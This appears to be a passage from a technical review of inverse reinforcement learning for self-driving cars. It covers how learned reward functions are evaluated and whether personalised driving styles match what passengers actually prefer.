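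People can also rank gambles, which shows how much worse they consider one outcome than another. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A drive with a 10% risk of crashing, but otherwise safe, earns 4 on average, so it scores higher than staying parked. If someone would rather stay parked, their ranking differs from the reward's on one of the six pairs of these four options, which gives a TAC of 0.67.

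Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners used the TAC score to choose between reward functions for a small simulated task. It raised their success rate at picking a reward that trained a good policy by 41%, and 82% of them preferred having it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used TAC because training policies for their long simulated tasks took too much computation. They ranked 500 trajectories, all with the same starting state, by the true and the learned rewards. In one task, a language model received a realistic written goal for a fleet of automated cars on a highway and compared imagined trajectories, and the method learned a reward from these comparisons. TAC was 0.95 when the true reward was average speed. When the true reward balanced speed against safe distances, TAC was −0.03, so the learned reward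 ordered pairs of trajectories no better than chance. Rewards written directly by a language model scored 0.94 and 0.27, respectively.

A high TAC does not guarantee good driving, because TAC counts every pair of trajectories equally. Suppose a reward ranks 100 trajectories correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Then 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order and TAC is 0.96, but a planner that can choose any of the 100 will pick the worst.

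People can also judge the finished behaviour. Ratings are quick to collect, but one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. In a *blind comparison*, a person watches two drives without knowing which reward produced which, so loyalty to a method cannot affect the answer. Small studies need a lopsided result to make chance an unlikely explanation. If ten people each make one comparison, at least nine must choose the same method for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

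### Comparing behaviour with recordings

If researchers have only recordings, they can hold some out and test whether the learned reward predicts them. The *held-out likelihood* is the probability that the reward, combined with a model of the demonstrator, assigns to the actions in those recordings. This measure suits people who don't always act the same way, because a predicted 60% probability of passing wide can be right even if the driver sometimes stays behind.

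*Feature differences* compare averages, such as speed or following distance, between human drives and drives planned with the learned reward. They are easy to interpret, but a maximum-entropy learner matches the averages in its training data by design, so the comparison means little unless it uses drives that were not in that data. *Trajectory error* measures the distance between the planned and recorded positions at each moment. It can exaggerate harmless differences. For example, at 25 metres per second, a car that copies a driver's motion perfectly but one second late is always 25 metres from the recorded position.

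### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Accurate predictions on held-out drives are good evidence that a reward works in conditions like those in the recordings, but much weaker evidence that the reward is right. For example, on the road where drivers who kept away from the truck were always close to the central barrier, the held-out drives contain the same correlation as the training drives. A reward that mistakenly favors being close to the barrier will therefore pass the test however the data is split, and can still send the car along the barrier later.

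Changing the dynamics can expose a similar error. Gleave and colleagues designed two rewards for a small grid with a penalty zone called a cliff. When every move works as intended, both rewards have the same best route. When the robot may slip, one of them favors a longer route that stays clear of the cliff. Demonstrations without slipping therefore cannot show which reward the person has. Comparing the rewards directly reveals the difference, since the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

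Training a new policy on a learned reward can also show that the reward is bad, as it did for AIRL in the tests by Diwan and colleagues. Gleave and colleagues had found the same in the task with the wall. Policies trained alongside two AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but policies trained from scratch on those rewards scored −27 and −31.

A wrong model of the demonstrator can cause an error in the learned reward that testing its predictions won't reveal. Suppose the driver's true weights are (3, −2), but she perceives only half the real closeness of every gap. She then acts exactly like a driver with accurate perception and weights of (3, −1), who usually passes close. A learner that assumes accurate perception will infer (3, −1). Its predictions will be perfect on any number of held-out drives, but under the driver's true weights the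 car loses 1 on every truck it passes.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* warns of this kind of systematic error, because the real relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than the usual models. Asking the driver could reveal the mistake, since she might be alarmed to see how close the car really gets.

### Information missing from the recordings

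Sensible actions can look like mistakes if the recordings leave out what the person knew. For example, a driver might slow for a wet patch on a bend they took faster the day before. If the data contain only positions and speeds, the driver seems inconsistent.

Some gaps in the data are obvious, such as a stretch of road where the GPS signal dropped out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that can learn from trajectories with many such gaps by calculating the likelihood of the incomplete record directly. An unrecorded wet patch is harder to handle, because nothing in the data marks it as missing.

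*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much information of this kind could be missing. Its method first learns one reward for all the trajectories in the usual way. It then freezes that reward and gives each trajectory $n$ its own adjustment $z_n$, looking for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions look nearly optimal:

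$$\min_{z}\ \sum_n \lVert z_n\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{mismatch with the recorded actions} \le \zeta$$

Large adjustments suggest that the experts knew something important that is missing from the data. The method also shows where in the task the adjustments are needed. The researchers tested it on simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment, and records of how intensive-care doctors treated low blood pressure. In the two medical tasks, they hid some of the data.

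| Task | Information available to the learner | Actions matched before adjustment | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact | Position | 68% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two hidden facts | Position | 59% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All but one feature | 94% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 88% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and uninformative features | 55% | 13.56 |
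| Intensive care | Time only | 55% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the places where the hidden fact matters. Within each task, hiding more useful information led to larger adjustments, while adding uninformative features to the intensive-care data made almost no difference. This supports using the measure to compare datasets for the same task.

With the adjustments, the method matched about 90% of the doctors' actions, but each adjustment was fitted to the same actions it had to explain, so this figure doesn't measure how well the method predicts new ones. The method also assumes that the experts acted nearly optimally, so a doctor's real mistake would look like missing information too. A large adjustment can help an engineer decide where to investigate, but someone still has to find out whether, for example, the road was wet or the driver was careless.

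### Inspecting the reward itself

If a reward is a weighted sum of a few features, an engineer can read the weights and spot obvious errors, such as a positive weight on collisions. Checking a neural network requires other tools. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the reward. They then altered those parts by hand to test their explanations.

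Researchers trained one network on correct reward labels from a grid where an agent had to reach a goal square. The network should have output 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. A saliency map suggested that it used only the image after the move, not the goal's earlier position. The researchers guessed that it output 1 whenever no goal was visible, which normally happens only when the agent is standing on the goal. The output was close to 1 when they removed the goal from the image, and close to 0 when they showed two goals with the agent covering one.

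In the video game Seaquest, the most salient region was the score display. The network could predict the reward by checking whether the score changed, without learning much about the game. In Breakout, the score updates one step too late to help with this prediction, so the network attended to the ball. A learned driving reward could similarly, and mistakenly, depend on a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes.

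These findings show how a network computes its reward, but not whether the flaw will affect behaviour. In a new grid with two goals, the goal-square network gave clearly wrong values, but a policy trained on it performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that it would fail badly if the agent could reach an object that made all the goals disappear.

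### Checks for five or ten demonstrations

Holding out two of ten demonstrations removes a fifth of the training data and provides a very weak test. Suppose a driver passes wide 60% of the time and chooses each of two alternatives 20% of the time, and a learned reward predicts exactly these probabilities. On two held-out choices, this perfect model has a 64% chance of scoring no better or only slightly better than random guessing.

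*Leave-one-out* testing uses the data more fully. With ten demonstrations, the computer learns the reward ten times, each time from nine of them, and tests it on the tenth. This takes more computing time but no more human time. Each test should leave out a whole drive, because neighbouring moments of one drive are nearly identical. If the prediction for one drive is much worse than for the rest, that drive may contain a mistake or the only example of an important situation, or the reward may lack a feature that matters in that drive.

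Even without a true reward, an engineer can measure the distances between the ten rewards from the leave-one-out test. If removing one drive changes the reward a lot, the data do not yet determine it. Gleave and colleagues similarly suggest grouping rewards from different methods and trusting the larger groups more. But agreement is weak evidence when all the methods use the same feature list or the same wrong model of the driver.

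Other checks use no demonstrations. An engineer can change a truck's colour in the input and see whether the reward changes, or plan a drive on a simulated wet road and watch the result. The driver can also rank a few simulated trajectories, including some that a sensible person would not demonstrate. Ranking five trajectories gives ten pairs for computing TAC. The score is coarse, since one reversed pair lowers it by 0.2, but the trajectories can cover tight gaps and slippery roads missing from the demonstrations.

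## How well do learned rewards reproduce human driving, and is that what passengers want?

Rewards learned from recorded traffic predict a car's next few seconds fairly well, and better than simple hand-written driving rules. They capture differences between drivers much less well, and in a 2026 comparison IRL did slightly worse at this than behaviour cloning. Reproducing human driving also may not be what passengers want, because people in two simulator studies preferred, on average, a more cautious ride to a replay of their own driving.

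### Plenty of driving, but little from any one driver

People demonstrate driving whenever they drive, but demonstrations for a robot arm have to be made on purpose. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) uses a recording of nearly 3,000 vehicles on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. Each vehicle stays in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, so the dataset is large enough to show how people drive in general but has very little data on how any one person drives.

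*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes a "long tail" of rare situations, too varied for developers to prepare for every one.

A recording shows how other road users reacted to what the driver did, but IRL also has to score actions the driver didn't take, and nobody knows how others would have reacted to those. Huang and colleagues simulated these reactions by having the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths until the gap in front of them became too small. A standard car-following formula then made them brake.

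When the team switched these reactions off, the rewards fitted the training data slightly better but predicted new clips worse. With one reward for all drivers, the error in the predicted position five seconds ahead rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. In a model where other drivers never brake, many ordinary lane changes look like crashes, so the learner wrongly discounts options the driver really had.

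### What goes into a driving reward

Most driving studies use a weighted sum of a few features. This table follows the list of Huang and colleagues, which is typical.

| Feature | How they measure it | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Metres per second | Getting there sooner |
| Acceleration | Size of the acceleration, forwards and sideways | Comfort |
| Jerk | How fast the forward acceleration changes | Smoothness |
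| Headway | $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the gap to the next car in seconds | Perceived risk, in front and behind |
| Collision | 1 for a crash, otherwise 0 | Safety |
| Effect on others | Total braking that the car forces on the traffic behind | Courtesy |

The headway feature rises steeply as the gap closes, from 0.14 at two seconds to 0.37 at one second and 0.61 at half a second.

Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 because this gave more accurate predictions than learning it. Drivers in the recordings almost never crash, so the data show that the weight should be strongly negative but not how strongly. Removing the courtesy feature raised the error of the shared reward from 2.68 to 3.41 metres.

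### Learning the costs of a planner

An early paper on personal driving styles, *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015), uses maximum-entropy IRL. As a shortcut, it estimates the expected features from only the best trajectory under the current weights. Huang and colleagues object that this assumption is too strong because real drivers are often suboptimal and may have several equally good options.

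Wu and colleagues compared this shortcut with their own sampling method on their roundabout recordings. They also tested Levine and Koltun's local approximation and guided cost learning, the neural-network method. The table gives the average distance from the human trajectory in metres. "New road" means a merging scene with a different layout from the training data.

| Method | Car alone | Car alone, new road | Two cars interacting | Two cars, new road | Training time |
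|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 5–6 minutes |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 21–30 hours |
| Local approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 1–1.5 hours |
| Neural-network reward | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 30–40 minutes |

The neural network failed badly, and Wu and colleagues think that the training sets were too small for it. With this little data, four to six hand-picked features worked better than a flexible network. The errors of a few centimetres are less impressive than they look because the sampled trajectories start and finish where the driver did, which leaves only the path and timing in between to predict.

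Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving*, object that a planner can match a driver's average features and still choose wrongly, for example by following the truck that the driver passed and passing the one that the driver followed. They therefore chose the weights that bring the planner's trajectories as close as possible to the human ones:

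$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i\sum_j P(\tau_{ij}\mid w)\; d\big(\tau_{ij},\tau_i^{\text{human}}\big)$$

Here $\tau_{ij}$ is candidate trajectory $j$ in situation $i$, $P$ is the probability that the planner selects it, and $d$ is its distance from the driver's actual trajectory. The team applied this to lane changes and car following on Beijing motorways. The method fixes the problem with averages but, like any measure of trajectory error, penalises harmless differences in timing.

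Learned rewards have also been used in planners built for real cars. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, used IRL to tune the planner of a Volkswagen prototype. The planner compares about 4,000 trajectories in every planning cycle. Its reward has 12 features, including distance from the kerb, distance from the lane centre and a penalty for creeping forward when the car should stop. The planner enforces its safety constraints separately, so a badly learned weight can make the ride unpleasant but does not remove them.

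IRL reduced the distance between the planned and human trajectories by 22% on a straight test segment and 4% on a curvy one when it started from an expert's hand-tuned weights. When it started from random weights, the reductions were 73% and 43%. This is good evidence that IRL can replace a lot of tedious tuning, but weaker evidence that it beats an expert, because the expert had tuned one reward for general driving and IRL learned a separate one for each type of road. The experiment also left out the hardest part of traffic, because the team recorded only static scenes and switched off the detection of other road users.

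For DriveIRL (2022), Phan-Minh and colleagues trained a reward on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas and used it to drive a real car through heavy traffic there. They showed that IRL can work on a busy street, but they used more data than any individual owner could supply.

Research has since moved towards *end-to-end* models, single networks that turn camera and other sensor data into a planned path. According to Hu and colleagues, learned planners on real cars still mostly handle higher-level choices such as manoeuvres, while conventional methods run underneath as a safety layer.

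### One minute of one driver

The main evidence from this period for personal rewards comes from Huang and colleagues. They selected 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, from the motorway recording. They learned a separate reward for each driver from 35 five-second clips and tested each reward on 15 other clips of the same driver. For comparison, they learned one shared reward from 150 clips of 20 vehicles.

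The program generated about 30 candidate trajectories for each clip by combining a lane with a target speed. The average error after five seconds was 2.07 metres with personal rewards and 2.68 metres with the shared one. A standard pair of hand-written rules for following and changing lanes had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant speed gave 4.99 metres.

The individual rewards are also easy to interpret. One driver cared more about speed than comfort and avoided making others brake. The model gave a 75% probability that this driver would overtake on the right, where no car would have to slow down, and the driver did.

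Three details of the test make the personal rewards look better than they are, and the most serious is that the clips overlap. To fit fifty five-second clips into a minute of driving, they must start only about a second apart. Huang and colleagues split them at random, so a typical test clip shares around four of its five seconds with a training clip. The shared reward had this advantage for at most 20 of the 100 drivers.

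The error is also the smallest among the three trajectories most probable under the reward, while the hand-written rules produced only one trajectory. The program was given the recorded future movements of the surrounding cars, which a real car has to predict. When the team replaced these with predictions, the error rose to 2.32 metres for the personal rewards and 2.72 for the shared reward, so the personal rewards' advantage shrank by a third.

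The study shows that a reward can fit a particular driver in a particular minute of traffic. To tell whether it has captured a lasting style, researchers would need recordings of the same person on separate drives.

### How close a personalised car gets

In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 people driving four one-kilometre routes in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice, for a total of 20 drives and about 66 minutes.

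The team reduced each drive to ten numbers, such as forward acceleration, time to collision and lane changes per kilometre. They chose the ten measures that varied most between drivers and adjusted them for each route, since a speed that is aggressive in town may be timid on a motorway. To compare two sets of drives, $X$ and $Y$, they used a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

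$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+\text{MMD}}$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar drives and close to 0 for very different ones, and the bars denote averages. If the drives in $X$ resemble those in $Y$ as much as they resemble each other, the MMD is zero and the score is 1.

Dong and colleagues started with an end-to-end model that drives the same way for everyone and adapted it to each person. Their method trains a small network to convert a trajectory into the ten style numbers, then adjusts only the last part of the driving model so that the style numbers of its planned trajectories match the driver's. They compared this method with four alternatives. The table also includes the scores from comparing people with themselves and with each other.

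| Comparison | Style-match score |
|---|---|
| A person's drives with other drives by the same person | 0.941 |
| Adapted car with its driver: Dong and colleagues' method | 0.706 |
| One person's drives with another person's | 0.681 |
| Adapted car with its driver: behaviour cloning | 0.681 |
| Adapted car with its driver: preference learning | 0.680 |
| Adapted car with its driver: direct training on the style numbers | 0.669 |
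| Adapted car with its driver: IRL | 0.659 |

IRL came last, but the methods differ much less from each other than from the top row. By this measure, a car adapted with IRL or cloning drives no more like its driver than a randomly chosen stranger does, and the best method is only slightly better.

The ranking deserves some caution because the paper gives one average per method with no margin of error, and the winning method scored only 0.680 in the team's main experiment. That method also trains on the same ten numbers used to compute the score, which gives it an advantage over IRL and cloning. That advantage can't fully explain the ranking, since training directly on those numbers did worse than cloning. IRL is a family of methods, so one version's result doesn't show how well IRL would do with better features. Still, nothing in these results suggests that an hour of driving is enough for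 IRL to capture a personal style.

Fifty people also compared the adapted car with the original model, and 76% preferred the adapted one on one route and 72% on the other. Margins this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the car's general driving score had also risen, from 58 to 70, so people may have preferred it because it drove better rather than because it drove like them. Showing each person a car adapted to somebody else would have distinguished these explanations. The test did not include the IRL or cloning versions.

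### Questionnaires, instructions and sliders

Other recent systems let people state what they want instead of relying only on how they drive. For *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 people driving in 20 simulated scenarios each and gave them a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. One network converts the questionnaire into a short code, and another converts the recorded driving into a code. Training makes the two codes similar when they come from the same person and different when they don't. The driving model then takes the questionnaire code as an input.

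A new user therefore might not have to demonstrate anything. The team adapted the model to 25 of the drivers and kept five for testing. Ten evaluators rated, from 1 to 10, how closely the car's driving resembled that of four people. The car scored 8.7 and 8.3 for two drivers from the training group, and 7.8 and 8.0 for two from outside it. A rival method that adjusts the balance between speed and comfort scored between 3.5 and 6.2. These results are encouraging but come from very few drivers. The accompanying automatic test only checked whether the car's behaviour fell into the right cluster of similar drivers, which is much easier than matching an individual.

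The passenger can also give an instruction, such as being in a rush. A language model converts it into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, along with a preferred speed and a minimum time to collision, and an expert reviews them:

$$R = w_s R_{\text{safety}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_c R_{\text{comfort}}$$

This approach goes back to writing the reward by hand, except that a language model writes most of it. The car averaged 7.7 metres per second after aggressive instructions and 6.2 after conservative ones, but it successfully completed fewer routes after the aggressive instructions (67%, compared with 72%).

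Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *STAGE*, argue that a phrase like "drive a bit faster" is too vague, so they give the user a slider to adjust until the car feels right. Their system learns from pairs of examples to score how aggressive an action is, using the same formula that other methods use for preference queries.

To save human effort, the team used a scoring rule instead of people to judge the pairs. The rule counts higher speed, more throttle and driving close to another vehicle as more aggressive. So the slider reflects the designers' idea of aggressiveness, and users express their own preference only by setting it. A single slider also can't express every preference, such as accelerating briskly but keeping a large gap.

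A slider has the advantage of not assuming that people want to be driven the way they drive. All the methods that score resemblance make that assumption, including the questionnaire part of *Drive My Way*, which rewards the car for acting like its driver.

### The style that people choose as passengers

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption with 15 students. Each drove a simulated 9.6-mile track and came back on another day as a passenger. In each of four traffic tasks, they experienced four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers did not tell them that one of the rides replayed their own driving. To keep participants from recognising it, they changed the scenery and smoothed out some of the wobble on the expressway.

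On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was theirs, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. The style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their real style. One participant failed to recognize their own ride and complained that it left more room than they would have.

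One reading is that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. Another is that they enjoy a ride first and then conclude that it matched their own driving. Either way, a car that drives more cautiously than its owner may still feel familiar.

This finding did not hold for every participant or task. Only nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on any task. The difference was significant in two of the four tasks, and in one task people on average chose a slightly more aggressive style than their own. The statistical test treated each person's several choices as separate data points, which makes the evidence from 15 people look stronger than it is. Participants chose from only four styles, so the study shows the direction of their preference but not their ideal style.

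A larger study with a better simulator, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. It examined steering on a winding rural road, using a simulator that moves a full car cabin to reproduce the forces of driving. Forty-two people took part, but ten had to stop because of motion sickness.

The computer controlled the speed even while people were steering, so the study isolates how they take bends and make room for oncoming trucks. The 32 remaining participants then rated four automated styles in clear and rainy weather. The passive style cut corners only slightly, limited acceleration and moved away from oncoming traffic. The sporty style cut corners more and accelerated harder, and the third kept to the middle of the lane. The fourth replayed the participant's own steering, which the researchers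 had recorded without saying why.

| Steering style | Comfort, out of 10 | Satisfaction, out of 10 | Trust in the system, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.4 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Middle of the lane | 7.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Own driving, replayed | 7.1 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Sporty | 5.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

The passive style scored significantly higher than the replay on all three measures. Only 18% of participants clearly recognised the replay as their own driving. Oncoming trucks made people less relaxed under every style except the passive one, although only 15% clearly noticed that the styles reacted to trucks differently.

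The replay may have scored low partly because of unsteady steering rather than driving style. Half the participants had never driven a simulator before, and a replay includes every small correction they made with the unfamiliar steering wheel, while a smooth controller drove the other three rides. Even the car that simply kept to the middle of the lane beat the replay on comfort, which fits this explanation. A fairer test would estimate a person's preferences from their driving, use them to plan a smooth drive, and compare that with a more cautious one. IRL is well suited to producing such a drive because it is meant to infer the driver's goal without copying the small steering corrections.

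Earlier studies also disagree on whether people prefer their own driving style. Haselberger and colleagues cite several in which people did, others in which they did not, and two in which the answer depended on age. Studies find a dislike of aggressive automated driving much more consistently than a dislike of one's own style.

### Learning the difference

If people want to be driven differently from how they drive, more demonstrations of their driving will not help a system learn the style they want as passengers. Basu and colleagues suggest learning how the two styles differ and supplementing the demonstrations with other kinds of input.

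In the truck problem, a deviation could be a correction to the reward weights:

$$w_{\text{ride}} = w_{\text{drive}} + \Delta$$

Suppose a driver has weights of 3 on time saved and −2 on closeness. A gap that saves one unit of time for 1.4 units of closeness scores 0.2, so the driver takes it. If the same person minds closeness a little more as a passenger, changing the weights by $\Delta = (0, -0.5)$, the gap scores −0.5 and the car should wait. The usual wide pass, with one unit of each feature, scores 0.5, which is still positive, so the car should still make it.

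A manufacturer could estimate an average $\Delta$ from a group of people who both drive and rate rides, then apply it to every new customer with no extra effort. But an average correction would give the wrong driving style to people like the six who never preferred another style to their own. The correction would also have to vary by situation, because the gap between actual and preferred style differed significantly between Basu and colleagues' tasks. Weather may matter too, since rain made participants in the steering study less relaxed with both the passive and the sporty style.

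Preference queries can adjust the correction for each person. Starting with a demonstration and then asking for comparisons worked for DemPref and makes sense here too, with two changes. The person should make the comparisons as a passenger, since the goal is to learn how they want to be driven. The learner should also give the demonstration less weight on features such as headway and cornering, where driving and riding preferences seem to differ, so that a few answers can override it. None of these driving studies tested this combination.

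Haselberger and colleagues note that people might accept a more aggressive driving style once they trust automated cars, so a style learned in the first week may need updating later.

For predicting other traffic, though, people's actual driving is the right target. To merge, a car must predict whether the driver in the next lane will make room, and that driver's preferences as a passenger are irrelevant. The same recordings can therefore be used both to predict other drivers and to plan the car's own driving, but a manufacturer should not simply copy the reward learned for prediction into the planner.
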